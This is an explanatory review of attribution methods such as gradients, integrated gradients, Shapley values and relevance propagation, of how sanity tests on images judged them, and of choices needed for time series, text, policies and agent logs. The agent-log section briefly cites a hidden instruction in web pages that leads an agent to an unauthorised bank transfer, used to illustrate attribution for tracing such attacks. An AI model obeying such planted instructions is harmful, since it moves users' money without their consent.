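# Do attribution methods tested on images stay trustworthy on time series, text, learned policies and agent logs?

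## What attribution methods compute and what makes one trustworthy

An attribution method scores each part of a model's input by how much that part contributed to one chosen output. For example, it can score every pixel when a neural network labels a photograph "gazelle", or every reading when a network predicts from a day of bedside readings that a patient will get worse. Each part that receives its own score is called a unit. The number being explained, such as the network's score for "gazelle" or "worse", is called the target output. A saliency map shows the scores over the input, usually as a heatmap.

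People use these scores to find faults in a model and sometimes to decide whether to act on a prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan, where the scores could help a doctor see which part of the image led to the prediction.

An attribution method assigns a score to each of a network's N input values to show how much it contributed to the output, which is a single number. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that infinitely many sets of N scores are possible for one prediction. Each method therefore needs an extra rule that defines "contributed", and two methods can give different scores without either containing a mistake.

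Researchers developed many of these rules, and ran most of the early tests, on image classifiers. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) compared such methods on time series in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* and described that use as relatively unexplored.

### The main families and their formulas

Write f(x) for the target output on the input x, and xᵢ for the value of unit i. The simplest score is the gradient:

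Rᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient for unit i measures how fast the output changes when that unit changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network computes the scores of all units, so gradient methods need little compute.

Gradients are also jumpy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image a very short way towards a second image that looks identical to a person, and the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply along the way. Their remedy averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

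Rᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

Each εₖ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For photographs, they chose a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. They chose both settings by looking at the maps.

A gradient describes sensitivity, which is different from contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with two investments whose value in ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar belongs in the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. To get those figures one multiplies the gradient by the input:

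Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Because of the multiplication, a unit whose value is 0 always scores 0. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black is coded as 0, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

Neither version copes with a function that has gone flat. Sundararajan and colleagues use f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, the commonest non-linear step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0. This function climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only thing that could have produced the output. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a reference input x′ that stands for "nothing there" (a black image, say), walks in a straight line to the actual input, and averages the gradient along the way:

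Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

Perturbation methods do without derivatives. They change or remove part of the input, run the model again and record the difference:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by v)

Here v is the replacement value. On images, this method is usually called occlusion, and it often covers part of the image with a grey square. Applied to each unit alone, it is called leave-one-out scoring and needs one run of the model per unit. The result depends on how much is removed at a time. When Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares of several sizes over the same picture, the map focused on the main subject only with the larger squares.

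Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, account for combinations of units. The method starts from the reference input, switches the units to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each switch. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each unit's changes. There are n! orders for n units, and a 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 units, so software samples a few orders at random. A second concern, raised by Sundararajan and colleagues, is that the partly switched inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the scores may then reflect the model's behaviour on such off-distribution inputs. Incremental scoring uses only the order in which the units occurred, which makes it a natural choice for sequences.

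Relevance propagation works backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to f(x), then pass that amount down layer by layer. Suppose neuron j receives zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ from each neuron i below it, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection, and adds a constant bⱼ, the bias. Its total is zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ. Under the basic sharing rule, neuron i gets from neuron j the amount

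(zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

and Rᵢ is the sum of what neuron i gets from all the neurons above it. The design aims at conservation: the relevances in every layer should add up to f(x). With the basic rule this holds exactly only when the biases are zero, because each bias absorbs the fraction bⱼ/zⱼ of its neuron's relevance. The shares can also become enormous when zⱼ is close to zero, so implementations add a small stabiliser ε to the denominator, and that absorbs a little more.

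Relevance propagation overlaps with gradient methods, although it looks different. Ancona and colleagues prove that on a network whose only non-linear steps are ReLUs, the basic relevance propagation rule with its stabiliser gives the same scores as gradient times input. In their experiments with other non-linear steps, such as the sigmoid, the rule diverged from the other methods and gave no meaningful scores. DeepLIFT, a closely related method, shares out the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on a reference input.

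### One function, different scores

A function of two inputs is enough to separate these methods. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. One can picture two smoke detectors wired to one siren. Either detector is enough to set it off, and both have gone off. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the paper that introduced DeepLIFT in full, use a small network of this kind to show what happens when a signal saturates. In network form the function is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

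At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well into the function's flat region, so both gradients are 0, and multiplying them by the inputs still gives 0. SmoothGrad's scores are also close to 0. The gradient is 1 where the noisy sum is below 1 and 0 elsewhere, so each score equals the probability that the noisy sum falls below 1. With σ = 0.2, that probability is about 2 in 10,000.

Leave-one-out gives the first input a score of f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0, and the second input also scores 0. But removing both inputs at once drops the output from 1 to 0.

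Integrated gradients follows the straight path through the points (α, α). Each derivative is 1 until α reaches one half and 0 afterwards, so each input scores 0.5. Shapley values average over the two possible orders of the inputs. In each order, the first input scores 1 and the second scores 0, so each input again averages 0.5. Incremental scoring uses only one of those orders, so if x₁ arrived first, it scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

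Relevance propagation gives both inputs 0 because the output neuron's bias absorbs all of the relevance. The hidden neuron's total is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the output neuron receives 0 from below and 1 from its own bias. Bach and colleagues allow the user to pass the absorbed relevance back to the neurons below. Dividing it equally at both layers gives each input 0.5.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
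|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad (σ = 0.2) | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Incremental, x₁ first | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All of these numbers are calculated correctly. Leave-one-out is the right method for finding out whether the siren would have stayed silent without the first detector. It would still have sounded, so the score is 0. The 0 does not mean that the first detector played no part. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the whole output among the detectors, and incremental scoring shows at which step the output arrived.

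The 0.5s should not inspire much confidence either, because the two inputs here are interchangeable and any method that treats them alike must split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example without that symmetry, min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), again with reference (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, the smaller input, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. Leave-one-out now errs in the other direction, by giving too much credit. Removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the total is twice the output.

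A different formula would not remove the difficulty, because one score per unit cannot represent interactions between units. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for the methods they studied, the scores of every group of units add up to the change in output on removing that group only when the model behaves linearly. In the siren example, both scores must be 0 to match the single removals, but they must sum to 1 to match the joint removal.

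This kind of redundancy is common. Wang and colleagues note that a dog in a photograph is still recognisable after a pixel or two is removed, and a model may change its prediction only when the head and body are both removed. Gradients and leave-one-out are the methods most likely to miss a cause when another can take its place.

### Four kinds of input

**Time series with several variables.** The input is a table with N variables as rows and T time steps as columns, such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level for every minute of a day. In the setting Ismail and colleagues study, a classifier reads the whole table and returns one score per class after the last time step. The attribution method then returns one score per cell. Their synthetic tables have 50 variables and 50 time steps, so the method returns 2,500 scores for a single prediction. A user may prefer scores for whole time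 steps or whole variables. Neighbouring readings of one variable are often nearly equal, so the siren problem arises here too.

**Text.** A language model or text classifier reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The target output may be a class score, such as "positive review", or the log-probability of the next token. The network first turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. Derivatives can be taken only with respect to these numbers, so a gradient method must combine many values into one score per token. A common reference input is an all-zero embedding. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies relevance propagation to text classifiers, giving every input variable a signed score for or against each possible class. The attention layers of current language models need their own rules for sharing out relevance.

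**Policies trained by reinforcement learning.** A policy is the function an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. The input is one observation, perhaps the last few frames of a video game or the joint angles of a robot. For each available action, the network returns either the probability of taking it or an action value, which is an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes it. The target output is usually the number for the action the agent took, and sometimes the difference between that number and the one for the second-ranked action. When the observation is a screen, the saliency map looks like one from an image classifier. But each action changes what the agent observes next, so a unit that explains one action may explain little about how the game went.

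A language-model agent works in many steps, and its log records the instructions, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and actions in order. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, treat the log as a list of components c₁, c₂, …, counting a tool call and its result as one component. The user picks a component y to explain, such as an unauthorised bank transfer, and every component before it is a candidate cause. In their collection, the group with the shortest logs averages between six and seven components per log, and the longest single log has 97. One component can be a long document, so *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) splits the task into two levels, scoring components first and then the sentences inside the high-scoring ones.

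Both of the scoring rules that Chen and colleagues try on logs use the probability p that the model assigns to the target behaviour. The incremental score of a component is

log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ) − log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

and the leave-one-out score is the drop in log-probability, averaged over the tokens of y, when cᵢ alone is missing from the log. Suppose two web pages in a log both contain the same hidden instruction to transfer money. Incremental scoring is likely to blame the first page, and leave-one-out may blame neither.

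### Faithful and plausible

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it matches what a person would expect the model to use. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model. The judge might be better off with no explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is, regardless of whether it is faithful or whether the model was right.

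Looking at a saliency map can show only that it is plausible. Ancona and colleagues compare two maps for a network that recognises handwritten digits. On an image of a zero, integrated gradients gives high scores to the empty space in the middle, while occlusion does not. A viewer may well prefer the integrated gradients map because a blank centre is a sensible clue to a zero, but that preference comes from what the viewer knows about zeros.

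Explanations can improve people's decisions without showing what the model used, so better decisions don't establish that a method is trustworthy. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with better-looking highlights, and their accuracy would rise, even though the highlights would not show what the model had used. Scoring a method by its agreement with human labels of the "right" evidence has a similar problem, because a model can reach its output using other evidence.

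These warnings apply differently to different kinds of data. Almost nobody can look at 2,500 cells of sensor readings and say which ones should matter, so even plausibility is hard to judge. With text and agent logs, attributions can seem plausible too easily, because a reader can make up a sensible story about nearly any highlighted sentence.

Some researchers have turned to axioms, general properties that any good method should have. Sundararajan and colleagues did so because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a method's errors from the model's errors or from side effects of altering the data. One of their axioms, implementation invariance, requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad satisfy it, while DeepLIFT and relevance propagation do not, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations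 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). Axioms can rule out a method, but they are little help in judging whether a particular map is right. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness and treat interchangeable inputs alike, yet they give different scores for min(x₁, x₂).

Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, because a list of scores simplifies a non-linear model. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find inputs where the scores and the model disagree. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary across models, tasks and regions of inputs. On that view, good results on photographs don't show that a method is faithful on sensor data or agent logs, and anyone using it there has to check again.

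Three kinds of check recur in the literature. A randomisation test scrambles the model's weights or its training labels and checks whether the attributions change, since scores that stay the same cannot depend on what the model learned. A deletion test removes high-scored units and, separately, low-scored ones, and checks whether removing the high-scored units changes the output more. A planted-answer test uses data or a model built so that the units the model must use are known in advance, and compares the scores with those units.

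## What the tests on images showed

Researchers often used to judge a saliency map by looking at it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this can be very misleading. They compared maps from several attribution methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. An edge detector uses no neural network or training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps and often highlighted the parts of a photograph that seemed relevant to the label.

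### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed the randomisation test to replace judging attribution maps by eye. The tester computes a map for the trained network, replaces learned weights with random numbers, computes the map again for the same image, and measures how similar the two maps are.

They scrambled the weights in three ways:

- **Full:** every layer at once.
- **Cascading:** from the output layer down towards the input, with a new map after each step. For Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, this took 17 steps.
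- **Layer by layer:** one layer at a time, with all the others left as trained, to find out which layers a method depends on.

In a separate version of the test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the same kind of network until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training set and can only guess on new images. If its maps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the method cannot be explaining how images relate to labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses.

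They used four measures of similarity. Two are rank correlations between the pixel scores, one of which ignores the signs of the scores. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of the edges in each map. To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps for 50 photographs with pure noise. All four measures were close to 0, so a value well above 0 means two maps share some structure.

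The plain gradient and GradCAM both passed the tests. GradCAM scores regions instead of single pixels. It takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each one by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and keeps only the positive values.

Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers scrambled. This gradient method sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network, which produces crisp, attractive maps. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the GradCAM map, also failed. One network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, and its guided backpropagation map after training was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights.

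Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network were randomized. The rank correlation between the original and new scores stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed when signs were included. Both methods multiply something by the input, and a picture multiplied by random numbers still looks like the picture. Displaying only the size of the scores removes their signs, which were the part that responded to the network.

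Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why a gradient map can resemble an edge detector's output. They took a very small network that slides one 3-by-3 filter w over the image x, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running over −1, 0 and 1

where a is 1 at positions where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a patch of plain sky, neighbouring positions are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At the edge of a wing some are on and some are off, and the gradient changes. This happens with almost any filter, including a random one. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that deeper networks behave in a similar way.

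### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images could explain some of the failures. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, contains one digit and nothing else. A random network may still respond to the strokes, so its map may highlight the digit, just as the correct map for the trained network does. The two maps then agree even though the method works correctly.

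To separate the two explanations, they built tasks in which a trained network should depend on different parts of an image than a random one. In one task they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged images. In another they put two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the two networks, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one.

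Yona and Greenfeld tested only guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, and their evidence is a set of example maps. These maps are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network on every task, but they don't help the person with the bone X-ray, whose map would still look the same if the network had learned nothing. It is therefore better to run the test on the task at hand, because a pass or a fail on someone else's images may not carry over.

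Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from contradictory results on two kinds of test. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one by one, with patches from a blurred copy and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did substantially better on this deletion test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. On the cascading randomisation test, guided backpropagation did much worse than those three methods.

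One reason is noise. The SSIM of two maps A and B contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so this factor is tiny and the method gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise. A gradient map may therefore pass because the network changed or because the map was noisy to begin with, and the similarity score cannot separate these causes.

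The other reason is that scrambling from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must give the grass a low score both before and after scrambling. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should change little.

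Strong signals also tend to remain stronger than weak ones after passing through random weights. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives input from two equally large groups of neurons, and every activation in one group is at least five times any activation in the other. A theorem in the paper implies that when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total is larger at most about 6 per cent of the time.

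Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the deletion test they used as the comparison has its own faults, so the contradiction alone does not prove that guided backpropagation is the better method. Their argument about noise still holds. They recommend using the randomisation test only as a pass-or-fail check of whether scrambling affects the map, and never to rank the methods that pass.

### Two repaired versions

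Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix these problems in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their first version of the test averages each map over noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained network's map with the scrambled network's. Fifty copies were enough for fairly stable results. The scores of gradient methods became noticeably worse, while those of guided backpropagation and relevance propagation hardly changed. The overall spread of scores changed only modestly. On one network, the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34.

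The second version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. Entropy is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly over many. The result of the test is the relative rise after scrambling the whole network:

(ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before

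For example, if a map's scores fall evenly into two bins before scrambling and into four afterwards, the entropy doubles and the result is 1. A map of pure noise has about the same entropy both times, so its result is roughly 0 and it no longer ranks best.

Hedström and colleagues applied this version to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. The rankings differed strongly from those of the original test, and guided backpropagation moved above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. No method consistently came first across the four combinations. In some, random scores still ranked above GradCAM, SmoothGrad or one form of relevance propagation, though by small margins.

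They also checked whether the tests themselves were reliable. A reliable test should give steady results when a little noise is added to the images or the network, and different results when the noise is disruptive. On a combined scale where 1 is perfect, the original test and both repaired versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. The repaired versions usually scored somewhat higher than the original, but often by less than the variation between runs.

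All ten methods changed to some degree when the network was randomized, so all of them pass the pass-or-fail version of the test, including guided backpropagation, the best-known method to fail in 2018. The test can detect a broken method or a programming error, but it helps users very little in choosing among established methods.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

A deletion test comes closer to measuring what most users want to know. On images, testers usually paint the highest-scoring pixels grey or some other uniform colour. The network may then fail because it lost the evidence it was using, or because the altered photograph is unlike the images it was trained on.

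Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a network loses because images with pixels removed look unfamiliar to it, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68 per cent of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained a new network on images altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53 per cent. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and most of the original drop came from their unfamiliar look.

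They therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The steps are:

1. Score every pixel of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the damaged test images. A larger fall counts as a better attribution.

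Hooker and colleagues used a small artificial dataset to show why retraining matters. Only four of its 16 features carried information about the label, and they removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which would make a completely wrong ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

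The full experiment covered 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs. It took 2,700 training runs, with five networks trained on each of 540 modified datasets. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than removing pixels at random, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad did not help either. Two relatives of SmoothGrad did far better than random removal. One averages the squares of the noisy gradients and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

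The gradient and integrated gradients may have described the original network accurately despite their poor results, because ROAR judges a method by new networks, which can learn to use evidence that the original one ignored. In the siren example, if a method identifies the detector that the network relied on, and ROAR removes it, a new network can learn to use the other detector. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone, and they remove pixels in stages partly for that reason.

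The sign of the scores matters here too. Squaring the scores, which moves large negative scores to the top of the ranking, was enough to lift the three basic methods slightly above random.

### Why blurry maps score well

ROAR has another weakness, related to the shape of the deleted area. An early hint came from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which ran ROAR on small photographs. GradCAM and one other method with smooth maps did slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing the maps from the paper's method closed the gap.

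In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished attribution maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant meant to remove some of ROAR's biases. Many of the improvements were small. The version they presented at a workshop in 2026 is the most recent of the image results here.

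Results from two kinds of random deletion suggest why. Song and colleagues removed the same share of each bird photograph, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle, without using any information about a network. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks after each kind of deletion.

| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered random pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
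| One random rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

A new network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a larger missing part such as a head. Blurring an attribution map groups its high scores together, so deleting the highest-scoring pixels removes solid patches and lowers accuracy further. Across the methods Song and colleagues compared, the smoothness of the unblurred maps alone accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

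This casts doubt on the success of VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. The two methods may score well because they find better evidence, or mostly because of the shape of the regions they remove, and the ROAR scores can't be used to tell which.

Song and colleagues also give an example in which ROAR gives the wrong method a better score. Two coins are tossed, and the label is the result of the first. Suppose a network relies on one of the coins, chosen at random, and an attribution method always identifies that coin correctly. When the network relies on the second coin, ROAR deletes that coin, and a new network can still predict the label from the first. A rule that always deletes the first coin removes the information about the label every time, so it gets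 the better ROAR score, although it contains no information about the network. ROAR measures how much information the deleted pixels carry about the label, which can differ from how much the network used them.

### Planted answers

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) avoided this confusion by deciding in advance what the network must use. They generated black images of 64 by 64 pixels containing up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. They labelled the images by a fixed rule, trained a network on them and checked on new images that it followed the rule.

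Two of the seven rules are simple because a single object decides the label, either the large box (present or absent) or the letter (A or B). The other five involve several objects. For example, one rule sets the label to 1 only if both boxes are present. Another requires the network to use the large box when the small box is present, and the letter when the small box is absent.

The main measure is the share of a map's total score that falls on the objects the network needs for that image. Kim and colleagues count a share above half as a success. A map that scored every pixel equally would put about 2 per cent of its total on the large box.

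On the simple rules, most methods passed the halfway mark on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and one other gradient method did not. Even on these rules, the maps got worse when irrelevant objects appeared in the image, because the methods assigned part of the score to those objects. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination of objects under both simple rules.

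Every method's average fell on the complex rules. Only one version of relevance propagation succeeded on every combination of objects under a complex rule, and only for the two-box rule. Under a rule that uses the small box when the large one is present and the letter otherwise, most methods did well on images with only the small box, but all of them failed on images with the large box.

The maps from integrated gradients, one of the best methods in the comparison, highlighted essentially every object, whatever rule the network followed. In one image the large box looked most important, although the network used only the letter. A user could not have discovered the rule from these maps.

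The black background probably made some methods look better than they are. If the network receives black as 0, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black reference input always give the background a score of zero, while the plain gradient may not. When Kim and colleagues put photographs of baseball stadiums behind the same objects, every method's worst result fell far below the halfway mark, even on the simple rules.

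These results also appear to conflict with those of Yona and Greenfeld, whose tasks had planted answers too. Guided backpropagation, judged by eye, pointed to the right object in their pictures. Kim and colleagues measured the scores and found that it put less than half of its score on the right object, even under the simple rules. Viewers notice the bright part of a map and tend to overlook faint scores spread over the rest, which can add up to more than half of the total.

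### What a pass on images certifies

Passing the randomisation test shows that the scores depend in some way on the network's weights. Failing is more informative, because a map that stays the same when all the network's weights are scrambled on the user's own task can't help the user find out what the network learned. A good ROAR score shows that the highlighted pixels together carried information about the label that the remaining pixels could not replace.

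Tests with planted answers come closest to certifying that an attribution method is faithful, but only for the kind of rule the tester planted. Kim and colleagues regard their results as roughly an optimistic upper bound on how well a method would do in messier settings. Users rarely know whether a real network follows a simple or complex rule, and often want the attribution map in order to find out.

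The rankings of methods transfer poorly, even from one set of photographs to another. The version of VarGrad or squared SmoothGrad that did best on ImageNet was not the one that did best on birds. Nearly all the networks tested were also convolutional, which means that they slide small filters over a grid of pixels, and this structure produces edges in gradient maps. The advantage of blurry maps depends on neighbouring pixels being able to substitute for one another. Song and colleagues expect that such biases may take a different form in text. A sensor reading can often substitute for the one a minute later, but a "not" in a sentence usually has no such substitute.

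## Setting up an attribution on data other than images

When computing a saliency map for a photograph, users by default score each pixel, explain the predicted class's score and replace missing pixels with black or grey. Sensor recordings, text and agent logs have no such defaults, so the user has to decide what counts as a unit, which number to explain and what to replace a removed unit with. Each decision can change which part of the input scores highest.

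### The unit

Small units show more detail, but a single reading or word fragment often means little on its own. Larger units take less compute to score. For a 50-by-50 table of readings, scoring whole time steps instead of single readings cuts the runs that leave-one-out needs from 2,500 to 50. Larger units also work better on repetitive data. Removing a whole window takes out nearly equal neighbouring readings together, so the model can't use one in place of another. But a high score for a ten-page document doesn't show which line mattered.

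The grouping also depends on the question. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, scored EEG recordings of brain activity by electrode, by time window and by frequency band. These groupings show where, when and at what frequencies the recordings influenced the network's output.

A perturbation method can remove a whole sentence and score it directly. A gradient method returns a score for each token, and users have no agreed way to combine these into scores for larger units. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the token scores within each sentence. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the Shapley values of word pieces to get word scores, which keeps the total unchanged. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives each turn of a conversation the score of its highest-scoring sentence.

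These rules can rank sentences differently. If one sentence has two tokens that score 0.4 each and another has ten tokens that score 0.1 each, the second ranks higher by sum (1.0 to 0.8), but the first ranks higher by average (0.4 to 0.1).

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, measured how strongly length affects the ranking. Their models answered questions from 15 quotes, some of which were text passages of a few dozen tokens and others images that take up hundreds. They scored each quote by its attention weights, the shares in which a model reads from each earlier position as it writes a token. The rank correlation between a quote's score and its length was +0.51 when they summed the weights and −0.60 when they averaged them. Leave-one-out, which hides one whole quote at a time, gave +0.09, so the models' actual reliance on a quote had little to do with its length.

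Neither sums nor averages worked better in every case. On one model, hiding the two top-ranked quotes damaged the response more when the ranking came from sums. On another, averages gave the better ranking for single sentences.

Shapley values also depend on the choice of unit, though less obviously. If an alarm sounds only when three switches are all on, each switch scores one third. If the user merges the first two switches into one unit and recomputes the values, that unit and the third switch each score one half. The third switch therefore gains credit although the alarm has not changed.

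Summing also lets positive and negative scores cancel, so a sentence with strong evidence on both sides can have a total near zero. Taking absolute values first prevents this but loses the direction of the effect. It can also distort signals. Hsieh and colleagues show that taking the absolute value of scores that oscillate 10 times a second produces a pattern that repeats 20 times a second, so a reader looking for the brain rhythm behind a prediction would identify the wrong frequency.

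A poor choice of unit often produces a ranking that follows unit length, so the correlation between rank and length is worth computing. Another check is to change the unit size and see whether the same material still ranks highest. When Yan and colleagues merged one-second pieces of video into two-second and four-second pieces, the top fifth of the video overlapped with the original selection by 0.60 and 0.50, on a scale where 1 means identical. Random rankings gave 0.15. The selection was therefore far from arbitrary, but it did depend on the unit, and they recommend fixing and reporting the unit length.

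### The target output

A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Wang and colleagues allow either a raw score or a probability as the target output. But a raw score can rise without affecting the decision. For example, if a unit adds 2 to the raw score of every class, the probabilities stay the same, yet an attribution of the raw score credits that unit with 2.

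Probabilities avoid this problem but barely change when the model is confident. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the gap between the two raw scores. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. It doesn't change the ranking of units within one input, but it makes attribution scores for a confident prediction look much smaller than those for an uncertain one.

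Action values resemble raw scores. When an agent is about to collect a large reward, all its actions may have high values, and the inputs that signal the reward then get high attribution whichever action the user asks about. Attributing the difference between two action values removes what they share and leaves what favours one action over the other.

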